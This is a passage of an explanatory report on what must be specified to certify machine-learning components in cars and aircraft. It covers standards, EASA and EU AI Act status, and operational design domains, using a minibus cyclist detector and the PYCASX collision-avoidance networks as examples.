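# What must be specified before a machine-learning component can be certified: system context, expected behaviour and assumptions

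## What certification requires and how machine learning changes the task

Certification is a formal decision that a product meets the safety rules for its kind. A public authority makes this decision for aircraft and, in Europe, for cars. In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles and answer to the regulator afterwards. In either case, the decision applies to a particular product in a particular use and rests on evidence that someone outside the design team can examine.

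A machine-learning (ML) component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include a sign detector in a car and a runway detector in an aircraft. The component consists of one or more trained functions, called ML models, and the processing around them. It sits inside an encompassing system, which is the vehicle, aircraft or machine that acts on its output. Whether a missed sign matters depends on the car, the road and the driver, so an assessor needs a written specification of the component, the encompassing system and the conditions of use before any test result means much.

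### From hazard to test: a conventional example

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. In a minibus with a powered sliding door, an obvious hazard is the door opening while the bus moves and a passenger leans on it. Engineers judge how bad the outcome could be and how likely it is, then write a requirement, which is a statement that the finished product must satisfy: "The door controller shall keep the door locked whenever vehicle speed exceeds 3 km/h." A programmer turns this into a line of code that keeps the door locked if the speed signal is greater than 3. A tester sets the speed to 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 km/h and presses the door button each time. A good tester also unplugs the speed sensor, and may discover that no requirement covers a missing signal.

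Verification checks that the product meets its requirements, for example that the lock holds at 3.1 km/h. Validation checks that the requirements were the right ones. 3 km/h may be too fast for an elderly passenger to step out, or nobody may have thought of the bus rolling backwards down a hill. A controller with either fault can still pass every verification test. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US government's advisers on science and engineering, places both checks in a sequence of eight steps. The sequence runs from hazard analysis and risk assessment through mitigation, safety requirements, design, and verification and validation to monitoring in service and the certification documents.

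An assessor can follow the door's chain in both directions, a property that engineers call traceability. Every line of code should lead back to a requirement, and every requirement to a hazard. Code that answers to no requirement must be justified or removed. Tests at three speeds are convincing, even though they cover a tiny sample of all possible speeds, because anyone who reads the code can see that it makes a single comparison and will treat 50 km/h exactly as it treats 3.1 km/h.

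### What training removes

Suppose the manufacturer now wants the same door to stay shut when a cyclist is approaching along the kerb. The hazard is clear and the requirement is easy to state. A camera films the kerb side, and a trained model labels each image "cyclist" or "no cyclist".

No line of code corresponds to the new requirement. The model may hold millions of numerical weights, and no single weight represents a wheel or a rider. Training adjusted the weights together until the outputs matched the labels on the example images. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, count this loss of trace links among the main obstacles to approval. They also describe a less obvious obstacle involving structural coverage, the share of the code that tests have exercised.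 Software testers measure it to find untested branches. In a neural network, every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single image yields 100% coverage and the figure no longer helps distinguish good testing from bad.

The requirement is also hard to express in terms of the input. For the door lock, the input is speed, a single number that a threshold can divide. A greyscale picture of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 values, or roughly 10^24,082, and nobody can write down which of them show a cyclist. The National Academies make the same point about cars in images. Their report adds that formal methods, which prove a property for every input within some range, cover only narrow classes of image change and do not scale to large networks. Verification then has to rely on testing, without the readable code that made three test speeds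 enough for the door lock.

A trained model's errors also differ from random hardware failures. A relay wears out at random, so engineers can assign it a failure rate and install a second one as backup. A trained model with fixed weights does not wear out. If it misses a recumbent bicycle at dusk, it will miss the same image every time, on every bus in the fleet, and a second copy of the model will miss it too. Programming mistakes are also systematic, but a reviewer can hope to find them by reading the code. Reviewers cannot find a network's blind spots by reading its weights, so these stay unknown until some input exposes them. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European standards group for AI in aviation, attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems, whereas Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable and follow the distribution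 of the training data. For a model that no longer learns in service, Bezzecchi and colleagues have the better description, because chance affects how often the bus meets an input that the model gets wrong, not how the model responds to that input.

### Why high average accuracy does not fill the gap

A very good score cannot stand in for the missing links. On a test set of 100,000 images, 50 of which show cargo bikes, a model that misses all 50 and gets everything else right has an accuracy of 99.95%. A model that detects every cyclist but raises 50 scattered false alarms has the same accuracy. The first model endangers every cargo-bike rider who passes, while the second occasionally makes passengers wait a few extra seconds for the door to open.

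The score also depends on the mix of cases as much as on the model. If the bus moves to a city where one image in 50 shows a cargo bike, the accuracy of the model that misses every cargo bike drops to about 98%, although the model itself has not changed. The National Academies describe a familiar medical example, in which an imaging system is trained on a university hospital's patients and then used in a hospital with a very different population.

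Learning algorithms usually minimise the average error over the training set. The National Academies note that they do this partly by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones. A model may also score well because of a coincidental pattern in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background to identify bears, and it would have scored well on a test set with the same pattern.

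More test data narrows the uncertainty about a component's average performance and its performance in any subgroup the testers thought to sample. It reveals little about conditions nobody sampled, and deciding which conditions to sample is already part of specification.

### The National Academies' diagnosis

The 2025 study concludes that ML components currently "fall short of safety-critical standards". The National Academies attribute this to statistical assumptions that discount rare events and do not guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions.

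They start from the specification, which in conventional design is a written functional description of each component. For a learned component, they argue, the set of training examples is the specification, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples gets an answer between theirs. Many systems also work in an open world, where unfamiliar objects turn up even under the conditions the engineers designed for. Developers can add one detector for novelty and another for leaving the intended operating conditions, but both are usually learned components with errors of their own. These detectors are valid only if the training data vary in every way that future surprises will, which nobody can check before deployment.

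The committee proposes keeping the V-model, the standard engineering sequence that runs down from requirements to implementation and back up through testing, but changing what goes into it. Engineers first break the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario and component, they specify how much training data to gather, what properties the data must have and what accuracy to aim for, with stricter targets where errors would do more harm. A separate verification team writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. Components must also output calibrated uncertainty, so that 99% of the outputs given a probability of 0.99 are correct. The vehicle can then slow down or move closer for a better look when a component's uncertainty is high. After release, an outer loop of data collection and retraining deals with new situations as they appear.

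"The data are the specification" seems too strong as advice to a certifier, though it accurately describes what the training algorithm receives. A folder of street images does not record that missing a cyclist is worse than a false alarm, or at what distance a detection comes too late for the door motor to stop. The committee's own remedy depends on people writing such things down for each scenario. A written specification is therefore still needed, but it can no longer cover individual lines of code, so it has to be more exact about the component as a whole and the conditions around it.

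### How the standards divide the work

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply to road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken speed sensor that reports zero and so causes the minibus's door to unlock at 40 km/h. It grades hazards from A to D by severity, exposure and the driver's ability to control the situation, with D the most demanding. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the intended function is not good enough for the situation, such as when the model misses a cyclist at dusk even though the camera and computer are working. ISO/PAS 8800:2024 adapts both standards to AI elements in vehicles, with guidance on deriving their safety requirements, managing their data and arguing that they are safe. A PAS, or publicly available specification, lets ISO put a document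 into use before there is consensus for a full international standard.

Aviation standards divide certification work by engineering level. ARP4754 covers how a company develops an aircraft and its systems and assigns requirements to individual hardware and software items. ARP4761 describes methods of safety assessment, including the functional hazard assessment, which classifies the effects of each function's failure. DO-178C covers the software items, and DO-254 covers the hardware.

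The classification of a failure fixes the development assurance level, which determines how much rigour the developer must show.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin or extra crew workload, possible injuries | 62 |
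| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or extra workload | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The level depends on what the function does, whatever technology implements it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not treat an ML component more leniently for being a small part of a larger system. EASA will at first accept only applications whose ML components contain no level A or B items, and only models trained offline on labelled examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Its early example is a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace, at level D, that suggests cruise altitudes to the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose it because a bad suggestion does little harm with a pilot in the loop. A network that an automatic landing depended on would normally be level A or B, so there is no agreed route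 to assurance for the applications where people most want it.

In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that publish many aviation standards, set up a joint committee to develop a standard for ML. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed whether the existing standards suited a typical ML development. The standard meant to fill the gaps is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA, describes a first issue limited to supervised models that do not adapt in service, and to level C and below. The draft standard treats the models and their data processing as one bounded unit, the "machine learning constituent", which corresponds to the ML component. It adds a development process for that unit between ARP4754 above and the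 software and hardware standards below.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA thinks the draft focuses on the development process at the expense of evaluating the trained model that flies. The agency expects applicants to write requirements for measurable properties of that model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input. This concern has some merit. DO-178C can rely on process because reviewers can also read what the process produced, which they mostly can't do with a neural network.

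### What binds whom in December 2026

All the standards above are voluntary, but in aviation the FAA and EASA formally accept DO-178C as a means of complying with their binding rules. A company that chooses not to use it must persuade the authority that it complies in another way.

ED-324 has no such standing yet. SAE International and EUROCAE gave June 2026 as the target for publication while the committee was still working through some 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot. In late October 2026, EUROCAE still listed the document as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

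EASA has a proposal for rules and a guidance paper, and neither is binding. The proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, is dated 10 November 2025, and EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA's replies were still outstanding in September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave its expected date as 2026, and Ryan described it in September as still to come. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the task, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from initial airworthiness to ground handling.

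The guidance is EASA's concept paper. In Issue 02, of March 2024, EASA cautions that its objectives are not definitive guidance, but offers them to applicants for use until rules exist. Proposed Issue 03 followed on 3 June 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules. It also extends the guidance to what EASA calls Level 3 AI, or advanced automation, and EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August. On 5 December 2026 EASA still labelled it "Proposed". (EASA's AI levels describe how people and machine share the work. They are separate from the assurance levels A to E, which describe how bad a failure would be.)

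The binding text is the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and most of its relevant duties do not apply yet. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to state its intended purpose, including the context and conditions of use. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must also draw up technical documentation that covers, among other things, the design, data, testing and limits of performance, and must then keep it up to date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the EU product law listed in Annex I.

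Even then, the Act's high-risk requirements will mostly apply to cars and aircraft indirectly. Both fall under Section B of Annex I, where only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the article on technical documentation is not among them. The substantive requirements have to come from sector law instead. For aviation, the European Union now requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account whenever it adopts implementing rules on AI safety components, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to those requirements. The same amendment moved machinery to Section B, and the Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company developing a learned component for an aircraft today therefore has no binding rules specific to machine learning, only general airworthiness law, draft guidance and whatever it can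 agree with the authority on its own project.

### What has to be on record

EASA advises other aviation authorities to ask applicants for the intended function, the operational limits, the human role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring before any talk of approval routes. For the minibus door and its cyclist detector, the developer would need to put the following on record, in roughly this order:

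1. The encompassing system and its concept of operations: the bus, the door motor, the passengers, and what remains the driver's job.
2. The operating conditions, first for the bus and then more finely for the detector. The finer set is the component operational design domain, the conditions, input ranges and distributions for which its developers designed it.
3. The required behaviour: what counts as a cyclist, from what distance, and what the detector must output when it cannot tell.
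4. Numerical performance targets, which engineers derive from the harm that the whole system may cause and how often.
5. Requirements on robustness to rain, glare and a tilted camera, on the time allowed for an answer, and on the training and test data.
6. The assumptions, meaning conditions outside the detector's control that must hold, such as a clean lens.
7. The ways the detector can fail, along with its functional insufficiencies, the shortcomings that can contribute to harm although nothing has broken.
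8. A mitigation measure for each of these, with a recorded link between the two.
9. The safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the bus, with this door, is acceptably safe for this use.

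## Describing the system and its operating conditions

In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its "declared operational domain". An applicant first declares that domain for the whole system, then derives the component's operational design domain (ODD) from it.

EASA's concept paper lists what an applicant must show but doesn't prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) propose an ordered procedure in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). They test it on PYCASX, an experimental program that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Next-generation collision avoidance systems rely on tables of precomputed advice that are almost too large for certified aircraft computers. PYCASX uses neural networks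 to compress these tables.

| Step | Input | Output | What EASA asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | The current system and the reasons for changing it | Users, tasks, division of work, scenarios | CO-01: the users, with their roles, responsibilities and expertise. CO-02: each user's goals and high-level tasks. CO-04: the documented concept, with its limitations and assumptions |
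| System operational domain | The scenarios, and any standards for that kind of system | A list of conditions in which the system may or may not operate | Also CO-04 |
| Functional decomposition | The concept of operations | A tree of functions and a preliminary architecture | CO-06: the system's functions, down to the lowest level |
| Allocation | The function tree and the architecture | The functions and requirements that fall to the ML component | Also CO-06: a part of the system for each function, with the ML parts marked |
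| Component ODD | Everything above | Parameters with their ranges and distributions | DA-03: the parameters, each traced to the system's domain where it has a counterpart there |

### From the pilot to the network

A concept of operations describes the system as its users see it. The user of PYCASX is a pilot, on board or remote, flying en route through European class C airspace. The pilot's aircraft and any intruder must both carry ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts an aircraft's position, speed and altitude. When the two are on a collision course, PYCASX displays and announces a manoeuvre, which the pilot checks is safe before flying it. EASA wants the scenarios in a concept of operations to cover degraded operation as well as normal flight. Werner and colleagues also ask for scenarios in which the aircraft has left its design conditions, to show what the system falls back on.

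The system operational domain turns this description into conditions that an engineer can check one by one. The PYCASX table has 37 rows. It includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and airspeeds up to 600 knots, and excludes adverse weather, terrain and structures. If an excluded condition applies, the crew must not use the system or must switch it off.

The concept of operations and the table can become inconsistent, so Werner and colleagues call for a consistency check after every change to either. Mismatches are easy to miss, as their own case shows. The concept of operations confines PYCASX to European airspace, but the table allows every latitude and longitude. This is probably harmless, since the networks ignore absolute position. A similar mismatch in altitude or equipment could put an aircraft outside its tested conditions even if its paperwork were in order.

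Functional decomposition starts from the system's main job and splits it into functions until none can be split further. Werner and colleagues recommend naming each function with a verb and a noun, such as "select advisory", because a general name leaves designers free to choose the technology. PYCASX has three main functions: to detect other aircraft, to work out whether there is a risk of collision and what to do about it, and to tell the pilot. ML is used only to choose the manoeuvre, which is part of the second function, with one component for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. The receivers, the calculation of closest approach, the selection among competing advisories and the cockpit display remain conventional.

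Allocation makes the component's problem much smaller than the system's. The system domain allows up to 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 75 aircraft within the 20 nautical miles that the radio link must reach. The networks deal with one intruder at a time. If avoiding two intruders requires opposite manoeuvres, conventional software has to resolve the conflict, and a perfect test score for the networks is not evidence that it will.

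### Where the component ends and who acts on its output

An ML component includes the processing that its model needs, so the applicant has to set the boundary between that processing and the rest of the system. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, shows why the position of this boundary matters, using the example of a road-sign detector in a self-driving car. Software first evens out the light levels in each camera image, removes sensor noise and resizes the image. The detector then draws boxes around possible signs, and a classifier labels the contents of each box.

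The first stage may also reject images that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera. If the component includes this filter, the model's developers can assume a minimum image quality, but the component has an extra output, "no usable image", which the car must be able to handle. Hawkins suggests that a rejected image could put the whole vehicle into a safe state. If the component includes only the model, its tests may start from images that have already been cleaned, and then nobody is responsible for errors in the resizing step.

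The detector's output goes to an object database, which combines the detections with data from parallel channels and passes the result to the decision software. The database has limited room, so it merges and discards objects, and a stop sign can be lost after the detector has found it. Parallel channels can also lower the performance needed from the detector. For example, Hawkins mentions that the car's GPS position may indicate how likely a stop sign is at a given place. An applicant who relies on this in the system analysis can accept a weaker camera channel, but must then leave the GPS data out of the component's own test score to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

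Defining the system boundary also includes specifying who acts on the output, because EASA's AI levels depend on this. At Level 1 the system gives a person information (1A) or suggestions (1B), such as a radio frequency, and the person decides. At Level 2A the system can carry out an action such as an automatic landing, while the pilot monitors everything and can override it at any time. At Level 2B it shares decisions with the pilot, as a virtual co-pilot would. At Level 3A a person intervenes only when alerted, for example to end the flight of one drone in a fleet, and at Level 3B there is no person to intervene. The system's highest capability determines its level, and EASA expects the applicant to assume the higher level if in doubt.

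PYCASX fits Level 1B. If an engineer connected the same networks to the autopilot with unchanged weights, the result would still be a new system to specify. The pilot would no longer check that the manoeuvre is safe, so another function would have to check for terrain or a second aircraft. The list of users under CO-01 and the delay between advice and action would also change. Test results for the networks alone might still apply, but results that depended on a pilot's judgement would not.

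### One term for two domains

In the car industry, "operational design domain" (ODD) means the conditions in which the whole driving system is designed to operate, such as roads, weather and speeds. Designers can split it into partial domains for particular functions. EASA calls the system-level conditions the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" only for the ML component. Hawkins uses the term in the automotive sense, and Werner and colleagues use it in EASA's. A claim that a detector "covers the ODD" can therefore imply different amounts of testing, depending on which definition is meant.

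For roads, ISO 34503:2023 and PAS 1883, a British taxonomy for automated driving first published in 2020 and with a 2025 edition, provide a common vocabulary at the system level. ISO 34503 sorts conditions under three headings, which Werner and colleagues also use for aircraft. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, such as a junction or a building. Environmental conditions cover weather and connectivity, such as a satellite signal. Dynamic elements cover other traffic and the vehicle itself. For the component ODD, Werner and colleagues add a fourth heading for influences from the rest of the system, such as position errors from the GPS receiver.

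ISO 34503 has a table format in which each row includes or excludes a condition. Any condition without a row is assumed to have no effect on the system. A missing row for low sun therefore looks the same whether the engineers tested for glare and found no effect or never thought of glare at all. Werner and colleagues require developers to validate the unwritten assumption that each omitted condition has no effect.

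Hawkins describes a detector's inputs in two ways. The semantic input space covers what is in the world, for example a stop sign half hidden by a branch in light rain. The syntactic input space covers the form of the data, such as the size and resolution of the image. Either can change without the other. For example, a new camera may record the same street at a different resolution, while a car driven from Britain into France meets different signs but still records images in the same format.

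A simple program can check the image size on every frame, but it usually can't check whether the scene belongs to the semantic space, because fog or a foreign sign reaches the computer only as pixels. The component ODD has to connect the description of the scene to the description of the image. EASA suggests adding parameters such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration, and Werner and colleagues include a step that translates conditions in the world into quantities the sensor can measure.

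### Why ranges alone are not enough

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, shows that a minimum and maximum for each parameter do not fully describe a component's operational design domain (ODD). Their method, a foundation for the draft standard ED-324/ARP6983, starts with three groups of parameters. Environmental parameters, such as air temperature and wind, lie outside the product. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, lie within it. System health parameters indicate whether the component must still work after, for example, a sensor failure. Each parameter has a range and, where relevant, a distribution that records how often its values occur. The ranges together form a box, but the real domain is often only part of it because some values cannot occur together.

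One example is an ML component for the take-off phase with only two parameters, altitude and Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound). The specified ranges are −1,300 to 15,000 feet and Mach 0 to 0.4, which form a rectangle on a graph. One corner represents an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet, but no airport is that high. An applicant who tests the whole rectangle wastes effort on impossible take-offs, and the share of the rectangle covered is misleading because it includes them.

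The specified limits can be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so a component specified for lighter aircraft will encounter speeds up to Mach 0.5 if an operator fits it to a freighter. Kaakai and colleagues also suppose that there is too little training data from runways below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. Because the component's domain still extends down to −1,300 feet, the software around the model must detect negative-altitude inputs and handle them another way.

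A missing parameter is harder to deal with than a wrong limit. In the example, the model takes only altitude and Mach number as inputs, not air temperature, although the same true airspeed gives a lower Mach number in warmer air. It receives an input at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet and gives the response that suits Mach 0.225. Both input values are well within their ranges. Kaakai and colleagues call such an input a novelty, meaning a point that the specified domain includes but a better description would have excluded. A monitor in service may never detect it, because the monitor would need the parameter that the specification lacks.

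As used here, "inlier" means only a point that a data-handling error has moved into the domain. For example, a scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000, and the model returns an answer for the wrong altitude. The specification may be sound in such a case, and comparing the value with a reading from a second, independent sensor is a better remedy than adding another parameter.

### Inside the domain but rare in the data

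The minibus from the previous section shows why distributions matter as well as ranges. Suppose the domain of its cyclist detector includes darkness and rain. The training set has 10,000 images, of which 1,000 show darkness and 1,000 show rain. If darkness and rain occurred independently, about 100 images would show both. But the camera crew never filmed in the rain at night, so there are none. Checking the range of each condition separately would not reveal this gap.

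A cyclist on a rainy night is inside the domain, so the detector's requirements apply in full, even if such an image is close to impossible under the training distribution. Images can also be common in the training data but outside the domain. For example, the developers might add footage from a moving bus to make training more varied, although the detector only has to work at a stop. EASA allows training data from outside the domain in exceptional cases, where a wider range for a parameter improves the model's performance.

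A runtime monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs therefore cannot replace one that checks the declared limits. Werner and colleagues have another reason for wanting the distribution recorded. An estimate of the model's performance no longer holds when the mix of inputs changes, even if every range stays the same, as when the minibus moves to a city with more cargo bikes.

### The collision-avoidance domain in detail

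Werner and colleagues derive the component ODD by taking each row of the system's table and asking whether it matters to the function that the component received. They then translate the surviving rows into the quantities the component works with, add sensor properties, and search domain models and existing datasets for anything missing. This is the result for the vertical component, next to the system domain it came from:

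| Condition | Whole system | Vertical component |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft for each aircraft | Difference of up to 10,000 ft either way |
| Vertical rate | Up to 5,000 ft/min, climbing or descending | The same |
| Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | No row |
| Terrain and structures | Excluded | No row |
| Time until loss of separation | No row | 0 to 60 s |
| Pilot's reaction time | No row | 0 s |
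| GPS error | No row | None |

The altitude row shows how the translation works. The vertical networks use only the height difference between two aircraft, not their absolute heights. If one aircraft climbs and the other descends, each at 5,000 feet per minute, they close 10,000 feet during the component's 60-second look-ahead, which matches the limit in the table. Terrain is left out because a separate warning system handles it.

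An earlier European research project on approving machine learning in aviation, MLEAP, described a similar system with six ranges: one time, two angles, two speeds and a distance. The DLR table for the horizontal component has 18 attributes and adds units, data sources and a column for distributions. It also includes a requirement that the pilot's own aircraft can turn at 3 degrees per second or faster. Werner and colleagues argue convincingly that such capabilities can change which advisory is best, since the same six numbers could describe a nimble aircraft and a sluggish one. Their table also limits the intruders to aeroplanes, whereas helicopters could be included in a dataset defined only by the six ranges.

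An error by Werner and colleagues shows why the units column is useful. They say the older list's speeds, which run up to 1,200, are in feet per minute, but that would limit an airliner to about 12 knots. The unit must be feet per second, which makes the maximum a more plausible 710 knots.

The DLR table is more detailed than the older list but covers a narrower domain. It extends 60 seconds ahead and 122,000 feet out, compared with 101 seconds and 185,318 feet in the older list.

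Werner and colleagues criticise the MLEAP list for lacking the distributions that EASA requires, but their own tables leave the distribution column blank for every attribute that varies. They explain that it cannot be filled in until the data exist. Yet they credit the distribution of turn capability, which is one of those left blank, with keeping the training data from favouring straight flight. As the take-off example shows, the table format also cannot express dependencies between parameters. If visual flight rules allowed a narrower range of some parameter than instrument rules, the table could show only the two ranges combined.

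Two values in the table, perfect GPS and a pilot reaction time of zero seconds, are also simplifications. At the table's greatest closing rate, two aircraft lose about 167 feet of vertical separation every second, so a real pilot's delay is significant.

For validation, Werner and colleagues checked the finished tables against 11 requirements drawn from EASA's objectives. They judged that they had fully met eight and partly met the three on identifying users, the users' goals and the component's parameters. Meeting the requirements shows that the procedure produces the right kinds of document, but not that the 18 attributes are the right ones. Nobody has yet trained or tested a network against this domain to find out.

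### Deriving a domain from recorded data

Experts produced the DLR tables by working from the top down. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), from the same institute, start from recorded states instead. They argue that people can often specify parameter ranges in advance, but that some dependencies, such as those involving weather, are almost impossible to specify.

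Each recorded state that belongs to the domain becomes an anchor point. The method places a bell-shaped function on each anchor, with a value of 1 at the anchor itself that falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x, it combines the values a₁(x) to a_N(x) from all N anchors into a single score, the affinity:

a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁(x)) × (1 − a₂(x)) × … × (1 − a_N(x))

Two anchors that each contribute 0.6 give an affinity of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A state counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold. The method sets the width of the bells from the typical gap between neighbouring anchors and gives isolated anchors narrower bells, so a stray recording does not enlarge the domain much. Where the records include states known to lie outside, the method shrinks the nearest bells until the affinity at those points falls below a chosen limit. It then uses held-back records to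 set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future states.

Christensen and colleagues applied this method to 622,110 recorded states for the vertical component and 385,925 for the horizontal one. They knew the true domain in both cases and could check the result with a million validation points. Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold, so almost every point the method placed inside the domain belonged there. Recall, the share of the true domain's points that the method placed inside, was much lower. At the threshold meant to exclude at most 10% of valid states, it was 0.592 for the vertical component and 0.461 for the horizontal one.

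The 10% limit applies only to new states that resemble the recordings, so these figures are consistent with it. Many of the validation points lay in parts of the domain that the recorded encounters did not cover. The method follows the distribution of the data, so for the horizontal component it left out more than half of the domain points in the test.

The method of Christensen and colleagues traces the distribution of the data well. A simpler approach is to draw a convex hull, the tightest convex boundary around all the data, but the hull also encloses any hole in the middle. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical domain and tested points from it. The hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of them, while their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once it had examples from the removed region. Their method did badly on a sparsely sampled artificial domain with five dimensions, where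 its standard settings and a fixed threshold gave an overlap with the true domain of less than 3%.

The main limit, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that their domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. It includes a dangerous condition if crews often flew through it and excludes a harmless one that nobody recorded. They have not tested the method on mislabelled records or on conditions that shift after development. It is also unclear whether EASA would accept a domain derived this way. Werner and colleagues found the concept paper ambiguous on this and chose the top-down reading. The method looks most useful as a check on an expert's table, because it can identify conditions that the table includes but the recordings lack.

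### Showing that tests cover the domain

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole component ODD, but it does not define how complete the coverage must be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a strict criterion. They divide each parameter into intervals, form every combination, and require at least one tested case in each combination that matters. Most of the method reduces the number of combinations first. Engineers do this by merging related parameters, working out which ones depend on each other, and removing combinations that are impossible or harmless.

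Their example is again vertical collision avoidance, with five variables:

- the height difference between the aircraft, in 100 intervals
- the vertical rate of each aircraft, in 32 intervals apiece
- the time until closest approach, in 60 intervals
- the previous advisory, with nine possible values

Multiplied together, these give 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues fix the intruder in level flight and ignore the previous advisory, which leaves 192,000.

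Physical limits rule out more combinations. An aircraft that can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute covers at most 533 feet in ten seconds. With a near-collision threshold of 100 feet, a height difference above 633 feet cannot become a conflict in that time. Encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically are also ruled out. That leaves 76,416 combinations, of which the group's existing simulations, 1.97 million rows of data, covered 2,001, or 2.62%.

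Those simulations were not designed for coverage, so the low figure does not measure the quality of the system. The method also lists the empty combinations, which the team can turn into new test scenarios. This is probably its most practical benefit.

Stefani and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the reduction as preserving every safety-relevant combination. The largest cut, from 55 million to 192,000, came from leaving out a manoeuvring intruder and the previous advisory, both of which can affect the correct advice. Restoring the intruder's vertical rate alone would bring the total back to about 6.1 million. Removing the diverging encounters is also questionable, because a wrong advisory could make a harmless encounter dangerous, and finding out would require testing those states.

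Coverage also depends on the domain that the applicant declares. The example by Stefani and colleagues uses height differences up to 1,500 feet and vertical rates up to 3,200 feet per minute, while the table by Werner and colleagues has limits of 10,000 feet and 5,000 feet per minute. Stefani and colleagues say they chose their numbers to demonstrate the process, which is reasonable, but 100% coverage of their domain would still leave most of the height range in Werner and colleagues' table untested. They also acknowledge that a covered combination shows only that a test took place there, not that the network gave the right answer.

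The three DLR papers share authors and a use case with a few well-understood variables. They are not evidence that the methods would work for a camera on a city street, where there are far more parameters and they are harder to name.

### When nobody can list every condition

Werner and colleagues hold that a domain is complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing, though they accept that no single taxonomy can serve all of aviation. A critic can object that nobody can finish such a list of attributes. An applicant can show that every row of a table has been tested, but this does not show that no rows are missing.

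One option is to refine the list of operating conditions as knowledge grows. Hawkins develops the road-sign detector's domain in stages, adding detail as tests reveal which features of the environment affect the output. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report any part of the input space where the component misses its requirements, so that the vehicle's engineers can act on it. Kaakai and colleagues want similar feedback from service, with an analysis of the inputs that fell outside the domain. This refinement works, but slowly, and in service developers can add a missing condition only after someone has encountered it.

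The other reply is to restrict the domain to conditions that the developers understand. Kaakai and colleagues do this when they exclude runways below sea level. But developers have to name a condition to exclude it, so they can't exclude a type of glare that no one has noticed. Restrictions on place and equipment partly solve this problem. If the bus company allows the automatic door only at 12 named stops, the developers can photograph every post, shop window and puddle there at all hours, and so control for thousands of features without naming them.

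A system can encounter things outside its specified operating conditions. A new kind of cargo bike can appear at the kerb of a familiar stop, and an aircraft without ADS-B can stray into airspace where PYCASX relies on every intruder to broadcast its position. Listing such an aircraft as excluded does not prevent it from entering that airspace. Someone outside the component has to keep it out, and the applicant has to record who is responsible and how a failure to do so would be detected.

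## Specifying what the component must do

The operating conditions describe where a component has to work, but the applicant must also specify what it has to do there. This is difficult for a camera that detects people or lane markings. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes a dictionary that defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot". Taken literally, this excludes anyone in a wheelchair. "Person" is closer to what the engineers meant, but it also includes passengers on a passing bus.

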